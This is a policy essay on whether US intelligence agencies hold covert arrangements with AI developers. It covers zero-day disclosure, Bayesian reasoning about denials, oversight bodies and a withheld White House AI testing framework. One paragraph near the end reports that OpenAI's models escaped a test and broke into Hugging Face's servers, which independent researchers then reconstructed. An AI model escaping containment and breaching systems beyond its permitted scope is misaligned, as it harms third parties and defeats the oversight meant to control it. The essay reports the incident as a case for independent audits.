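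Influence is a more reasonable worry than control. A former NSA director may share the agency's view of what counts as a threat, and may be more willing to trust assurances from old colleagues. He must also keep classified information from board members who lack clearance. Evidence that this affected OpenAI's decisions might appear in board minutes, in messages between Nakasone and the agency, or in testimony from a board member who lost an argument. Nakasone's appointment is documented, but the claim that the NSA controls OpenAI is inferred from little more than his career.

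### How the US decides whether to disclose a software flaw

A zero-day is a software flaw that the maker does not know about and so has had no days to repair. When an American agency finds one, it can tell the maker or keep the flaw for breaking into other people's systems. The government decides which to do through the Vulnerabilities Equities Process, where "equities" means the competing interests of the agencies involved.

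The government set up the process in 2010 but kept it classified until 2014. Zero Day's *U.S. Government Disclosed 39 Zero-Day Vulnerabilities in 2023, Per First-Ever Report* describes the steps in the original charter:

1. The agency that found the flaw sends a description to a secretariat and recommends disclosing or withholding it.
2. The secretariat has one business day to notify the other agencies, which have five days to say how disclosure or secrecy would affect their work.
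3. A review board tries to agree and votes if it can't. Its members include the NSA, the CIA, Cyber Command and the departments of Homeland Security, Justice, State and Energy.
4. If the board chooses disclosure, the agency has seven business days to carry it out. If it chooses secrecy, it reconsiders the flaw every year.
5. If the government learns that criminals or foreign hackers are exploiting a flaw it has withheld, the members have one business day to decide whether to disclose it after all.

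The board can also take a middle course by warning only selected organisations, limiting how agencies may use the flaw, or alerting the maker through unspecified "indirect means".

A revised charter in 2017 put the National Security Council, the president's committee on security policy, in charge. The charter favours disclosing a flaw unless there is a "demonstrable, overriding interest" in using it. But agencies don't have to submit flaws that they bought under a nondisclosure agreement or received from a foreign government under certain agreements. They only have to report these exclusions to the rest of the board.

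In fiscal year 2023, the government disclosed 39 flaws. The Office of the Director of National Intelligence's *FY23 VEP Annual Report Unclassified Appendix* says that 29 were new submissions and ten were cases from earlier years the board had reconsidered. Those ten cases document that agencies withhold some flaws, since the board must have earlier decided not to disclose them.

The appendix does not give the number withheld in 2023. Officials had previously said that the board discloses more than 90% of what it reviews. If exactly 90% of that year's new submissions led to disclosure, the board would have withheld about three in addition to the 29 it disclosed. Neither number would include the exempt flaws.

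The statute, as reproduced by Congress.wiki, also requires the unclassified appendix to give the number of disclosed flaws known to have been patched. The intelligence director's office said that the agencies do not collect that information.

In April 2014 researchers revealed Heartbleed, a serious flaw in software that many websites used for encryption. Bloomberg reported that the NSA had known about it for at least two years. The intelligence director's office replied that the agencies had learned of it only when the public did, and cited the review process as evidence that they would have disclosed such a flaw. That reply made the process public. The denial was specific and may have been accurate, but it made the process look more reliable than it had been, because it did not mention that agencies had largely failed to follow it between 2010 and 2013. Michael Daniel, who was President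 Obama's cybersecurity adviser, told Zero Day that only the NSA had been reviewing its flaws, and that it did so internally.

### Keeping the flaws that AI finds

The strongest version of this claim is that the NSA uses its access to new models and its connection to the GOLD EAGLE clearinghouse to collect security flaws and keep the best ones for its own hacking.

The agency has done this with flaws it found by other means. Former officials told The Washington Post that the NSA had used EternalBlue, a tool that exploited a flaw in Microsoft Windows, for more than five years. The NSA warned Microsoft only after learning that someone had stolen the tool. The thieves published it in April 2017, and the next month the WannaCry attack used it to spread to computers around the world, including some in British hospitals. In January 2020, however, the agency publicly reported a serious Windows flaw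 that it could have kept secret.

AI could give agencies a stronger motive to keep software flaws secret. *AI Could Shrink the Supply of Exploits Governments Rely On* (Ofonagoro, 2026) reports the cryptographer Matthew Green's argument that companies may use AI to find and repair flaws before anyone can exploit them, leaving fewer for the government. An agency with fewer flaws would value each one more. But a rival with a similar model could find the same flaw, so the agency would have less reason to expect it to stay secret. Withholding it would then leave American networks exposed in return for a short advantage.

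The review process was built for far fewer flaws. Anthropic said in April that Mythos Preview had found thousands of high-severity flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. A board that discusses flaws individually and disclosed 39 in a year could not handle thousands the same way. *After the Flood* (2026), by cybersecurity scholar Jason Healey and Michael Daniel, argues that the rules for retaining flaws need to change. If the rules stay the same, an agency might have to sort most of its discoveries internally, much as the NSA did before 2014.

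*NSA Tests Anthropic's Mythos Model on Microsoft Security Flaws* (Curry, 2026) reports that the NSA has used Mythos to look for flaws in Microsoft's software and compared the results with those from its other tools. No public account establishes how many flaws the NSA found or whether it told Microsoft about them. Morgan Adamski, a former executive director of Cyber Command, told Defense One to expect "a real equity conversation", because a flaw in an adversary's network may also exist in America's critical infrastructure.

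Flaws that officials discover themselves, in tests or operations, should go through the review process unless an exemption applies. It is less clear what happens to flaws that companies report to GOLD EAGLE. The charter, as Zero Day describes it, covers flaws discovered by the government, its contractors and its foreign partners, but not those reported voluntarily by other companies. The White House's launch statement presents the clearinghouse as a system to "receive and patch" flaws, which suggests that officials should pass on every valid report, but the statement is not binding.

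Katie Moussouris, a specialist in disclosing software flaws, said the Carnegie Mellon group that handles the reports doesn't have the money for enough analysts, according to Cybersecurity Dive's *AI-powered vulnerability clearinghouse faces deep skepticism, major challenges* (2026). Reports could then wait for weeks or months, and anyone with access to the queue, including foreign hackers, could exploit the flaws in the meantime. Moussouris thinks the database would be a "bug jackpot" for those hackers.

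Even so, the clearinghouse would be a poor source for an agency that wanted flaws to stay unpatched. Most researchers report directly to the software's maker, so GOLD EAGLE will receive only a small fraction of discoveries. The company that reported a flaw can also warn the maker itself at any time. A flaw that the NSA found alone, on its own machines, would be much more useful for that purpose.

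The strength of the evidence therefore depends on how the NSA is said to get the flaws. Agencies are documented to keep some flaws, and the NSA is reported to use Mythos to search for them. The claim that the NSA has kept a flaw found by an AI model is *inferred*, but strongly, because it assumes only that the agency treats the model like its other tools. The claim that the NSA takes flaws from GOLD EAGLE is also *inferred*, with much weaker support. The best evidence for it would be a leaked or captured hacking tool that used a flaw after a company had reported it and before the maker of the flawed product fixed it. Records of who had opened the report would then show whether the NSA had seen it.

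### The argument from history

People who find one or more of these claims convincing often rely on a general argument about how agencies behave. It has three premises and a conclusion:

1. Intelligence agencies made secret deals with the communications companies that mattered most.
2. AI developers now matter as much as those companies did.
3. Secrecy law would hide any such deals with AI developers.
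4. Such deals therefore probably exist.

The first premise is largely true. Famous cases are usually a bad sample, but SHAMROCK included all three of the main international telegraph companies, and PRISM covered most of the biggest American internet services. "Deals" is too loose a word, because the telegraph companies gave in to requests, while the internet companies obeyed legal orders under a statute that Congress had debated in public. Qwest shows that a large company could refuse. In nearly all these cases the agencies wanted what customers were sending, so the precedents support a prediction about user data much better than one about models or their weights.

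Whether AI developers matter as much depends on what an agency wants from them. They resemble the telegraph and e-mail companies in that they hold private conversations, but they are easier to avoid. Anyone sending a telegram abroad in 1950 had to use one of a few companies, whereas a careful spy today can run an open-weight model on his own computer. Developers also make a powerful tool, and in that respect they look more like arms manufacturers. Governments usually buy from arms manufacturers openly, even when they hide what they have bought.

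In the 1950s, the public knew that Lockheed built military aircraft, but not that it was building the U-2 spy plane for the CIA. The plane began flying over the Soviet Union in 1956, and the American public learned its real purpose only after the Soviets shot one down in 1960. A company that openly supplies the government can therefore also be building it a secret product, which gives some support to the claim about hidden models.

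The third premise is true of classified contracts and of surveillance orders, which can carry a permanent duty of silence. But it explains only why evidence might be missing, and evidence would also be missing if no deal existed. Secrecy law has also failed fairly often to prevent disclosure. Newspapers reported Britain's notice to Apple within weeks, and the NSA's use of Mythos leaked even sooner.

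Another objection is that agencies have less need for secret deals when they can buy access openly. The telegraph companies kept quiet partly because they feared prosecution, and Crypto AG's customers would have left if they had known who owned it. Neither problem arises when an agency buys a subscription to Claude or ChatGPT. The NSA's deputy director told a conference that he wanted access to "all the models", and Defense One called his remarks one of the clearest public signs of the agency's talks with developers.

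This objection is strong against the claim that developers must be supplying models in secret, but weak against the claims about bulk reading, hidden changes or withheld flaws, because those arrangements would work much less well, or not at all, if people knew about them. Users would move to another chatbot, customers would check their code, and the software's maker would repair the flaw. Open contracts might make a secret arrangement easier to hide, since engineers with security clearances would already have a reason to visit the agency.

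The conclusion is true if "such deals" means classified arrangements of any kind, because the Pentagon has announced agreements for classified networks and kept most of their terms secret. That does not make any particular covert arrangement probable, though history is a reason to start with a probability well above zero.

### What silence proves

A company's denial, or several years without a leak, should change the probability that a claim is true, but the size of the change depends on how likely that denial or lack of leaks would be if the claim were true. The numbers in this example are illustrative and do not estimate the chance of any real arrangement.

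Suppose there is a 20% chance that a certain agency has a secret arrangement with a certain developer. The odds are the chance that it exists divided by the chance that it doesn't, or 0.20 / 0.80 = 0.25. The developer then denies it. A company with such an arrangement would issue that denial 90% of the time, and a company without one would do so 99% of the time. Multiplying the odds by the ratio of those two figures gives

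0.25 × (0.90 / 0.99) = 0.227,

which is a probability of about 18.5%. The denial has barely mattered, because a company with something to hide would have said almost the same thing.

Three years then pass without a leak. If a real arrangement had a 10% chance of exposure each year, the probability of it staying hidden for three years would be 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.729. If there is no arrangement, there is nothing to leak, so the probability of no leak is 1. The odds that the arrangement exists therefore fall from 0.227 to 0.227 × 0.729 = 0.166, or a probability of about 14%.

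Changing one assumption at a time gives quite different answers.

| Change to the example | Final probability |
|---|---|
| **No change** | 14% |
| **Starting chance of 5%** | 3% |
| **Starting chance of 50%** | 40% |
| **Yearly chance of exposure of 3%** | 17% |
| **Yearly chance of exposure of 30%** | 7% |
| **Ten years without a leak** | 7% |
| **A detailed denial that a company with an arrangement would make only 30% of the time** | 5% |

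The starting probability affects the result most and is the hardest figure to justify. Two people who begin at 5% and 50% will still disagree after seeing the same denial and three years without exposure. Past cases do not settle the yearly chance of exposure either. SHAMROCK and Crypto AG suggest a few per cent, and Yahoo's scanning suggests much more, but these estimates leave out arrangements that nobody has exposed.

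A detailed denial is stronger evidence than a vague one because it is riskier to make if it is false. Apple's statement about the Supermicro chips was detailed and also ruled out a gag order. Yahoo's denial was less detailed and covered only the present.

The figures for the denial also determine how much a developer's silence should count as evidence. If an innocent developer denies the claim 99% of the time, it stays silent 1% of the time, compared with 10% for a developer with an arrangement. A refusal to comment would then multiply the original odds by ten and raise the probability from 20% to 71%. But an intelligence agency that refuses to confirm or deny anything as a matter of policy is about equally likely to refuse whether or not an arrangement exists, so its refusal should leave the probability unchanged.

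The calculation also treats the denial and the lack of leaks as independent evidence, but both depend on how many people know the secret. In SHAMROCK, only two or three people at each company did. With so few, the spokesperson would probably not know about the arrangement and would deny it sincerely, and leaks would be rare. If a denial is 99% likely whether or not the arrangement exists, and the yearly chance of exposure is 1%, the denial and three years without a leak lower the probability only from 20% to 19.5%. A scheme that needs dozens of engineers, such as retraining a public model, would be much harder to keep secret, so the lack of leaks is stronger evidence against it.

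Someone could reasonably suspect that a secret arrangement exists somewhere and still consider each specific claim very likely to be false. Suppose there are ten independent claims about particular companies and agencies, each with a 5% chance of being true. The chance that at least one is true is 1 − 0.95^10, or about 40%.

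## Who can check these arrangements

Outsiders can only estimate the chance that a secret arrangement exists, but some people have a legal right to check. What they can see depends on how the agency got access. A surveillance order normally involves a judge, but a purchase or voluntary loan usually doesn't, leaving Congress and officials inside the government to check it.

### The intelligence committees

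The House and the Senate each created an intelligence committee after the Church Committee's inquiry, and these committees authorise the intelligence agencies' budgets. By law the president must keep both committees "fully and currently informed" of intelligence activities, including significant ones still being planned, and agencies must supply the information the committees request. The committees could therefore ask to read any contract between the NSA and Anthropic and question the staff who use Mythos. Senator Warner's account of his talk with the NSA's director suggests that at least one member has asked about Mythos.

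However, officials decide which activities are significant enough to report, and members of Congress usually cannot reveal what they learn. After the September 11 attacks, the White House told only a few members about the NSA's warrantless surveillance. One of them, Senator Jay Rockefeller, wrote to Vice President Cheney in 2003 that he was neither a technician nor a lawyer and could not evaluate the programme without being able to consult anyone. A legislator briefed alone about an altered AI model would have the same problem.

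The committees' authority is also weaker outside the intelligence agencies. The Commerce Department, the Treasury and White House offices all take part in pre-release testing, and they answer mainly to other committees. Congress can deal with this by writing rules into law. Tech Policy Press' *December 2025 US Tech Policy Roundup* notes that the 2026 defence act included provisions on how military and intelligence agencies assess and use AI.

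Individual members of Congress can also apply pressure. Senator Wyden got the NSA to admit buying Americans' internet records by holding up the confirmation of its next director. Letters are weaker because officials can ignore them. Senator Warren complained in hers that the Pentagon had disclosed almost nothing in response to earlier requests. Committees can issue subpoenas, but the majority party normally controls that power. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that Democrats take control of Congress in January, so the administration's critics will soon have subpoena power.

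### The surveillance court

The Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court has 11 judges, chosen by the chief justice. It rules on applications for individual FISA orders and has reviewed the rules for Section 702, and the government must tell it when agencies break those rules. The court can therefore see a good deal of what agencies compel AI companies to hand over. It might also learn that an agency was using a language model to search collected messages, if the search affected the rules the court had approved.

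But an agency does not need the court's permission to subscribe to Claude, borrow an unreleased model, or buy browsing records from a data broker and analyze them with a model. The judges who know most about surveillance therefore do not regularly see purchases or voluntary access.

### Inspectors general and the privacy board

The NSA, the CIA, the Pentagon and the Justice Department each have an inspector general, who investigates waste and wrongdoing from inside the agency. Inspectors general can read classified files and contracts, interview staff and subpoena documents from suppliers. The NSA's inspector general is probably the official best placed to find out whether the agency took a model lent for testing and used it in a real operation. Inspectors general can also correct the official account, as the Justice Department's did after the FBI's dispute with Apple.

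Inspectors general can only recommend changes, and their independence is limited. The defence secretary can stop an inquiry by the Pentagon's inspector general on national security grounds, although Congress must be notified. In January 2025 President Trump dismissed about 17 inspectors general, including the Pentagon's. A judge later ruled the dismissals unlawful but did not reinstate the inspectors general. Two White House offices are closely involved in the testing framework, but the White House has no inspector general.

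The Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board, which wrote the 2014 report explaining how PRISM worked, can demand records from agencies, interview their staff, and ask the attorney general to subpoena people outside the government. Its remit is counterterrorism, so it could examine an AI tool that searches for terrorists but would have a much weaker claim to examine one that finds flaws in Chinese networks.

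The board is meant to have five members and needs three for a quorum. Trump removed its three Democratic members in January 2025, leaving only Beth Williams, a Republican. Two of the removed members sued and won, but an appeals court put the ruling on hold, and the board still had no quorum at the end of 2025. Without one, it cannot open a new investigation or issue a report as a board.

### Ordinary courts and staff who report wrongdoing

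An ordinary court can act only when somebody sues, and people who suspect secret surveillance rarely have the evidence to do so. In 2013 the Supreme Court dismissed a challenge to Section 702 because the plaintiffs could not show that the government was likely to collect their messages. A company can sue more easily because it knows what officials asked for. Anthropic's lawsuits revealed internal emails and memos, but a developer that is satisfied with its arrangement has no reason to sue.

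Rival suppliers provide another check. A company that loses a bid for an ordinary federal contract can protest to the Government Accountability Office, which works for Congress. But the office generally does not review awards of other transaction agreements, the looser contracts the Pentagon used for its AI prototypes.

Employees exposed Room 641A and, by Reuters' account, Yahoo's mail scanning. An intelligence employee or contractor can lawfully report an "urgent concern" to an inspector general, who has 14 days to decide whether it is credible. The agency's head then has seven days to send it to the intelligence committees. These deadlines don't guarantee that the committees receive a complaint promptly. In 2019 the acting director of national intelligence held back a complaint about Trump's telephone call with Ukraine's president for weeks.

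An Anthropic engineer working at the NSA under contract could probably use this route. Someone at the company's offices who noticed an odd arrangement would have less protection. A California law in force since January 2026 protects some staff at frontier developers who report catastrophic dangers, but quietly supplying a model to an agency would not normally count as such a danger. Giving classified details to a newspaper can lead to prosecution.

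| Overseer | Legal orders for user data | Purchases | Voluntary access |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Intelligence committees** | Yes, in secret | Yes, if they ask | The intelligence agencies' part, if they ask |
| **Surveillance court** | Yes, for FISA | No | No |
| **Inspectors general** | Their own agency's part | Their own agency's part | Their own agency's part; none at the White House |
| **Privacy board** | If linked to terrorism, and with a quorum | The same | The same |
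| **Ordinary courts** | Criminal warrants; other cases only if someone can sue | If a supplier or rival sues | If someone sues, usually for records |
| **Staff** | What they happen to see | What they happen to see | What they happen to see |

### A framework shown only to companies

No court has to approve the framework finished in August 2026, which sets the rules for early government access to models. Trump's June order classified the benchmark and its threshold but did not classify the framework. When Axios asked about the framework on 3 August, a White House official said that things being unclassified "doesn't mean we are going to broadcast them to everyone".

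Officials briefed selected companies the next day. Forlini lists Meta, Nvidia and several smaller companies among those present, along with the larger developers. Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* reported, citing three unnamed sources, that only participating companies would get the details. It was unclear whether any foreign government could become a trusted partner. The European Union declined to comment, and Britain did not respond.

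CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reported that the framework's text was still secret on 10 September. Semafor's *White House’s AI framework close-hold fuels industry concerns* (2026) reported that companies that were not invited may stay away because they do not know what they would be agreeing to. Its sources said officials were also planning a public event to promote the framework. Nolan (2026), in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private*, reported critics' fears that officials were quietly deciding who got a head start.

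### The lawsuit for the text

On 7 August Protect Democracy, a non-profit group that often challenges the administration in court, requested records under the Freedom of Information Act from the Treasury, the Commerce Department's export-control bureau, and the White House offices for cybersecurity and for science and technology. Its *Freedom of Information Act Request* (2026) covers the framework's text, the companies involved and the legal authority behind it, as well as the terms, participants and legal authority of GOLD EAGLE, the clearinghouse for software flaws.

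The group did not ask the NSA. That was probably sensible because a 1959 law lets the agency withhold almost any information about its activities, but it means even a complete victory might reveal little about how the NSA uses the models it can access.

Protect Democracy wanted a quick answer because developers release new models every few weeks or months, and each release could again be subject to rules the public had not seen. Congress also had to decide whether to extend a law, due to expire on 30 September, that shields companies from liability when they share information about cyber threats. A senior official had said at GOLD EAGLE's launch that the effort would be "fundamentally challenged" without the extension. The cybersecurity office replied that it needed more than 20 days. The Treasury and the export bureau did not respond within the legal deadline to the request for faster handling,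 and the science office asked the group to resubmit its request by another route.

Protect Democracy sued on 1 September in the federal district court in Washington (No. 1:26-cv-03064). Its *Complaint* (2026) argues that secrecy keeps the usual checks from working, since "Courts cannot review action they cannot identify" and Congress cannot oversee terms it has not seen. The group moved for a preliminary injunction the same day, according to its *Uncovering the Trump administration’s secret rules for AI model release* (2026).

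The science office made the first release within two weeks. Its 132 pages were almost entirely blacked out. In *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed*, Marcus (2026) found little in them beyond the names of two senior officials who had taken part in the discussions. The two sides then narrowed the request, and The Information reported that they had reached an agreement in September. But on 30 October the government refused to release any of the records it had found.

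That refusal is more informative than the blacked-out pages, because it came with an index of what the government was withholding. Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 AI Framework Records* (2026) describes 30 records totalling 60 pages:

| Withheld records | Length | Main grounds |
|---|---|---|
| "Voluntary AI Framework for Covered Models", 31 July | 7 pages | National security, a cybersecurity law, internal advice |
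| Draft executive order on AI security, 24 May | 7 pages | Internal and legal advice |
| 28 emails and letters to AI developers, 25 June to 17 September | 46 pages | National security, the same cybersecurity law, commercial secrets |

The index documents 28 messages in which officials told developers which trusted partners were "cleared" for early access to a covered model. The messages start during the dispute over Mythos and continue for more than six weeks after the framework was finished, so at least this part of the arrangement was operating in September. A White House official said in July that release decisions "rest entirely with the companies", which left out the officials' significant role in early access. The number of messages does not show how many models or partners were involved.

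The government cited the draft order as its record of the legal authority for both the framework and GOLD EAGLE. Trump did not sign that draft, and it would be odd if it were the only such record. A longer legal opinion may exist somewhere the agencies did not search, or officials may have thought that a voluntary programme needed no specific authority. The index lists no terms for taking part in GOLD EAGLE.

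### Whether the refusal is likely to survive

The national security exemption covers only properly classified information, yet the official implied in August that the framework was unclassified. Someone may have classified it later. The long-standing rules allow an agency to classify a document after receiving a request for it, but only document by document and with a senior official involved. If the text was already classified on 4 August, everyone who saw it at the briefing should have had a security clearance.

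The government's other grounds also look uneven. The cybersecurity law protects information that companies share with the government, so it seems a poor fit for a framework the government wrote itself. The exemption for internal advice is meant to protect discussion before a decision, so it is harder to use for final rules that officials apply to companies, especially after officials have shown those rules to outsiders. In 2013 a judge in the same court ordered the release of an unclassified presidential directive on foreign aid, rejecting the argument that it was a privileged presidential communication.

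The government has a better case for withholding the messages. It says it drew the trusted partners from confidential customer lists, which companies commonly keep private. The judge could examine the records privately and order a partial release, but judges usually defer to officials on what would harm national security. No ruling on the exemptions was publicly known by early December.

### The pause in CAISI's reports

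CAISI, the civilian testing unit, used to give outsiders some idea of what government testers had found. In June The Wall Street Journal reported, citing unnamed sources, that officials had told the unit to pause public reports on its model reviews while they carried out Trump's order. Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time* linked the instruction to a White House dispute over who should review models. The instruction is *reported* because no official text is public.

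In a 26 June letter to the White House about the instruction, copied to the NSA's director, Senator Budd praised the agency's expertise and did not object to its new role. He asked that CAISI continue its work alongside the NSA and publish "to the extent possible". His request would still let officials withhold dangerous details, and it is notable mainly as a complaint from the president's own party.

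CAISI's independence is also in doubt. *AP sources* (2026), an Associated Press story published by PBS News, reported in November that staff at the Commerce Department's testing centre had been asked to report informally to a White House office. The story calls the centre the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, which is apparently a new name for CAISI. If the report is right, staff may find it harder to voice disagreement with the White House about a model, even inside the government.

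### The case for secrecy

There are good reasons to keep a test of hacking skill secret. A developer that knew the threshold could train a model to score just below it and avoid review. If the questions leaked, they could end up in training data, and a high score would then be weak evidence of skill. Foreign hackers could also study the benchmark to learn which attacks the government expects and which it has missed.

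Developers want secrecy too, since they are handing over an unreleased product. *New AI Executive Order*, by the law firm Jenner & Block, says the order's confidentiality protections will be critical for those worried about further disclosure, including through public records requests. Thieves could also use a list of trusted partners to work out where to look for a powerful model.

None of this requires hiding the rules for handling a model. Protect Democracy says it wants only the "unclassified procedural and contractual architecture", not the benchmark or threshold. Knowing that an agency must delete its copy after 30 days would not help anybody pass a hacking test. Knowing what legal authority officials relied on, or whether the NSA may use a submitted model in its own operations, would not help either. This reply is convincing for the terms and the legal authority. It is mostly convincing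 for the names of participating developers, since several developers have already discussed their cooperation publicly.

The case for publishing names is weaker for the trusted partners, because a bank or water company might reasonably not want to advertise that it has an advanced hacking model. Officials could instead publish the selection criteria and the number of partners in each industry. That would help a rejected company judge whether it had been treated fairly, without giving thieves a list of targets.

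### What each remedy would reveal

Publishing the framework would be the simplest remedy, since it is apparently seven pages long. Readers could then learn whether agencies may keep copies and what they may do with a model or its test results, but not whether agencies followed the rules.

Developers already publish transparency reports that count demands for user data. They could add the number of unreleased models they have shared with each agency, which would show whether the NSA had received any. The law requires wide bands for counts of national security demands, but a band such as "0 to 99" would be useless here because it would cover every unreleased model a developer is likely to have. An exact number might identify the model, so a yearly figure published after a delay would be a reasonable compromise.

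Congress could require the agencies to report each model they receive, why they received it, and whether they used it operationally or kept a copy. Most of this would have to be classified, but an unclassified summary can still be useful. For example, the first public count of software flaws the government disclosed came from a report that Congress required. Agency heads already report exceptions to NSPM-11's contract rules to two White House advisers, and sending the same notices to the intelligence committees would take little extra work.

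Independent auditors can see things that neither Congress nor the public can. In July, OpenAI's models escaped a test and broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI invited two outside research groups, METR and Redwood Research, to investigate. According to Protect Democracy's complaint, the two groups reconstructed the attack from about 1,300 transcripts and published their analysis on the same day as OpenAI's 37-page report. Both came out within about six weeks of the incident.

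The administration has chosen a weaker form of audit. On 29 September it signed an accord with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and SpaceX. In December it gave them until the 31st to hire outside safety auditors. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) reports further deadlines in January for control standards and board reviews. The accord is nonbinding, according to a Semafor report quoted in Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026). *Trump's AI Task Force Gives Six Tech Giants Until Dec 31* (Faisal, 2026) says it carries no penalties for missing a deadline.

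These auditors are supposed to monitor the safety of the companies' models. Nothing announced so far lets them see what an agency does with a model on its own network. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, chairs the task force that runs the accord. He oversees the agencies that want the models, so he is an awkward choice to supervise a check on how those agencies get them.

Three bills in Congress would replace voluntary testing with legal duties, but none had become law by early December. All three would put a new regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models, according to Hashim and colleagues, but they differ in who would inspect the companies.

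| Bill | Who evaluates models | What the evaluation is for |
|---|---|---|
| **FRONTIER Act** | Independent organisations | Checking developers, without binding federal safety standards |
| **MONITOR Act** | Independent organisations | Deciding whether a model may be released |
| **SAFE AI Act** | Government staff inside the companies | Testing against government standards before internal or public use |

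The public would probably learn most about the companies from the FRONTIER Act. Its July version required model cards (documents describing a model), independent audits and reports of serious incidents (Ripon Advance, *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI*, 2026). Representative Lori Trahan, a cosponsor of that version, has since put forward a revised one. The MONITOR Act would turn the current informal approvals into a statutory licensing system, so a developer denied a licence would at least know which decision to challenge.

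The SAFE AI Act would give evaluators the closest view. They would test models before a company used them internally, so they might notice a special version built for an agency or a hidden change to the public one. But because they would be government employees, an administration that wanted to protect a secret arrangement could restrict what they saw or reported. The bill is still a discussion draft, and most of its measures would not start for 18 months after it became law.

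The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) argues that, with only about five frontier developers, government evaluation could be faster and more independent than a new industry of private assessors. That is plausible if the worry is that developers will influence their assessors. But an assessor outside both government and the developers is safer for detecting a private understanding between a developer and an intelligence agency, provided it has the clearances to see the agency's side. The institute also warns that the strength of a testing requirement depends on CAISI's capacity to keep up with new models.

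As Hashim and colleagues describe them, all three bills regulate developers rather than their government customers. An evaluator could find a model safe to release without learning that the NSA had a copy. To close that gap, Congress would have to require the agencies themselves to report.
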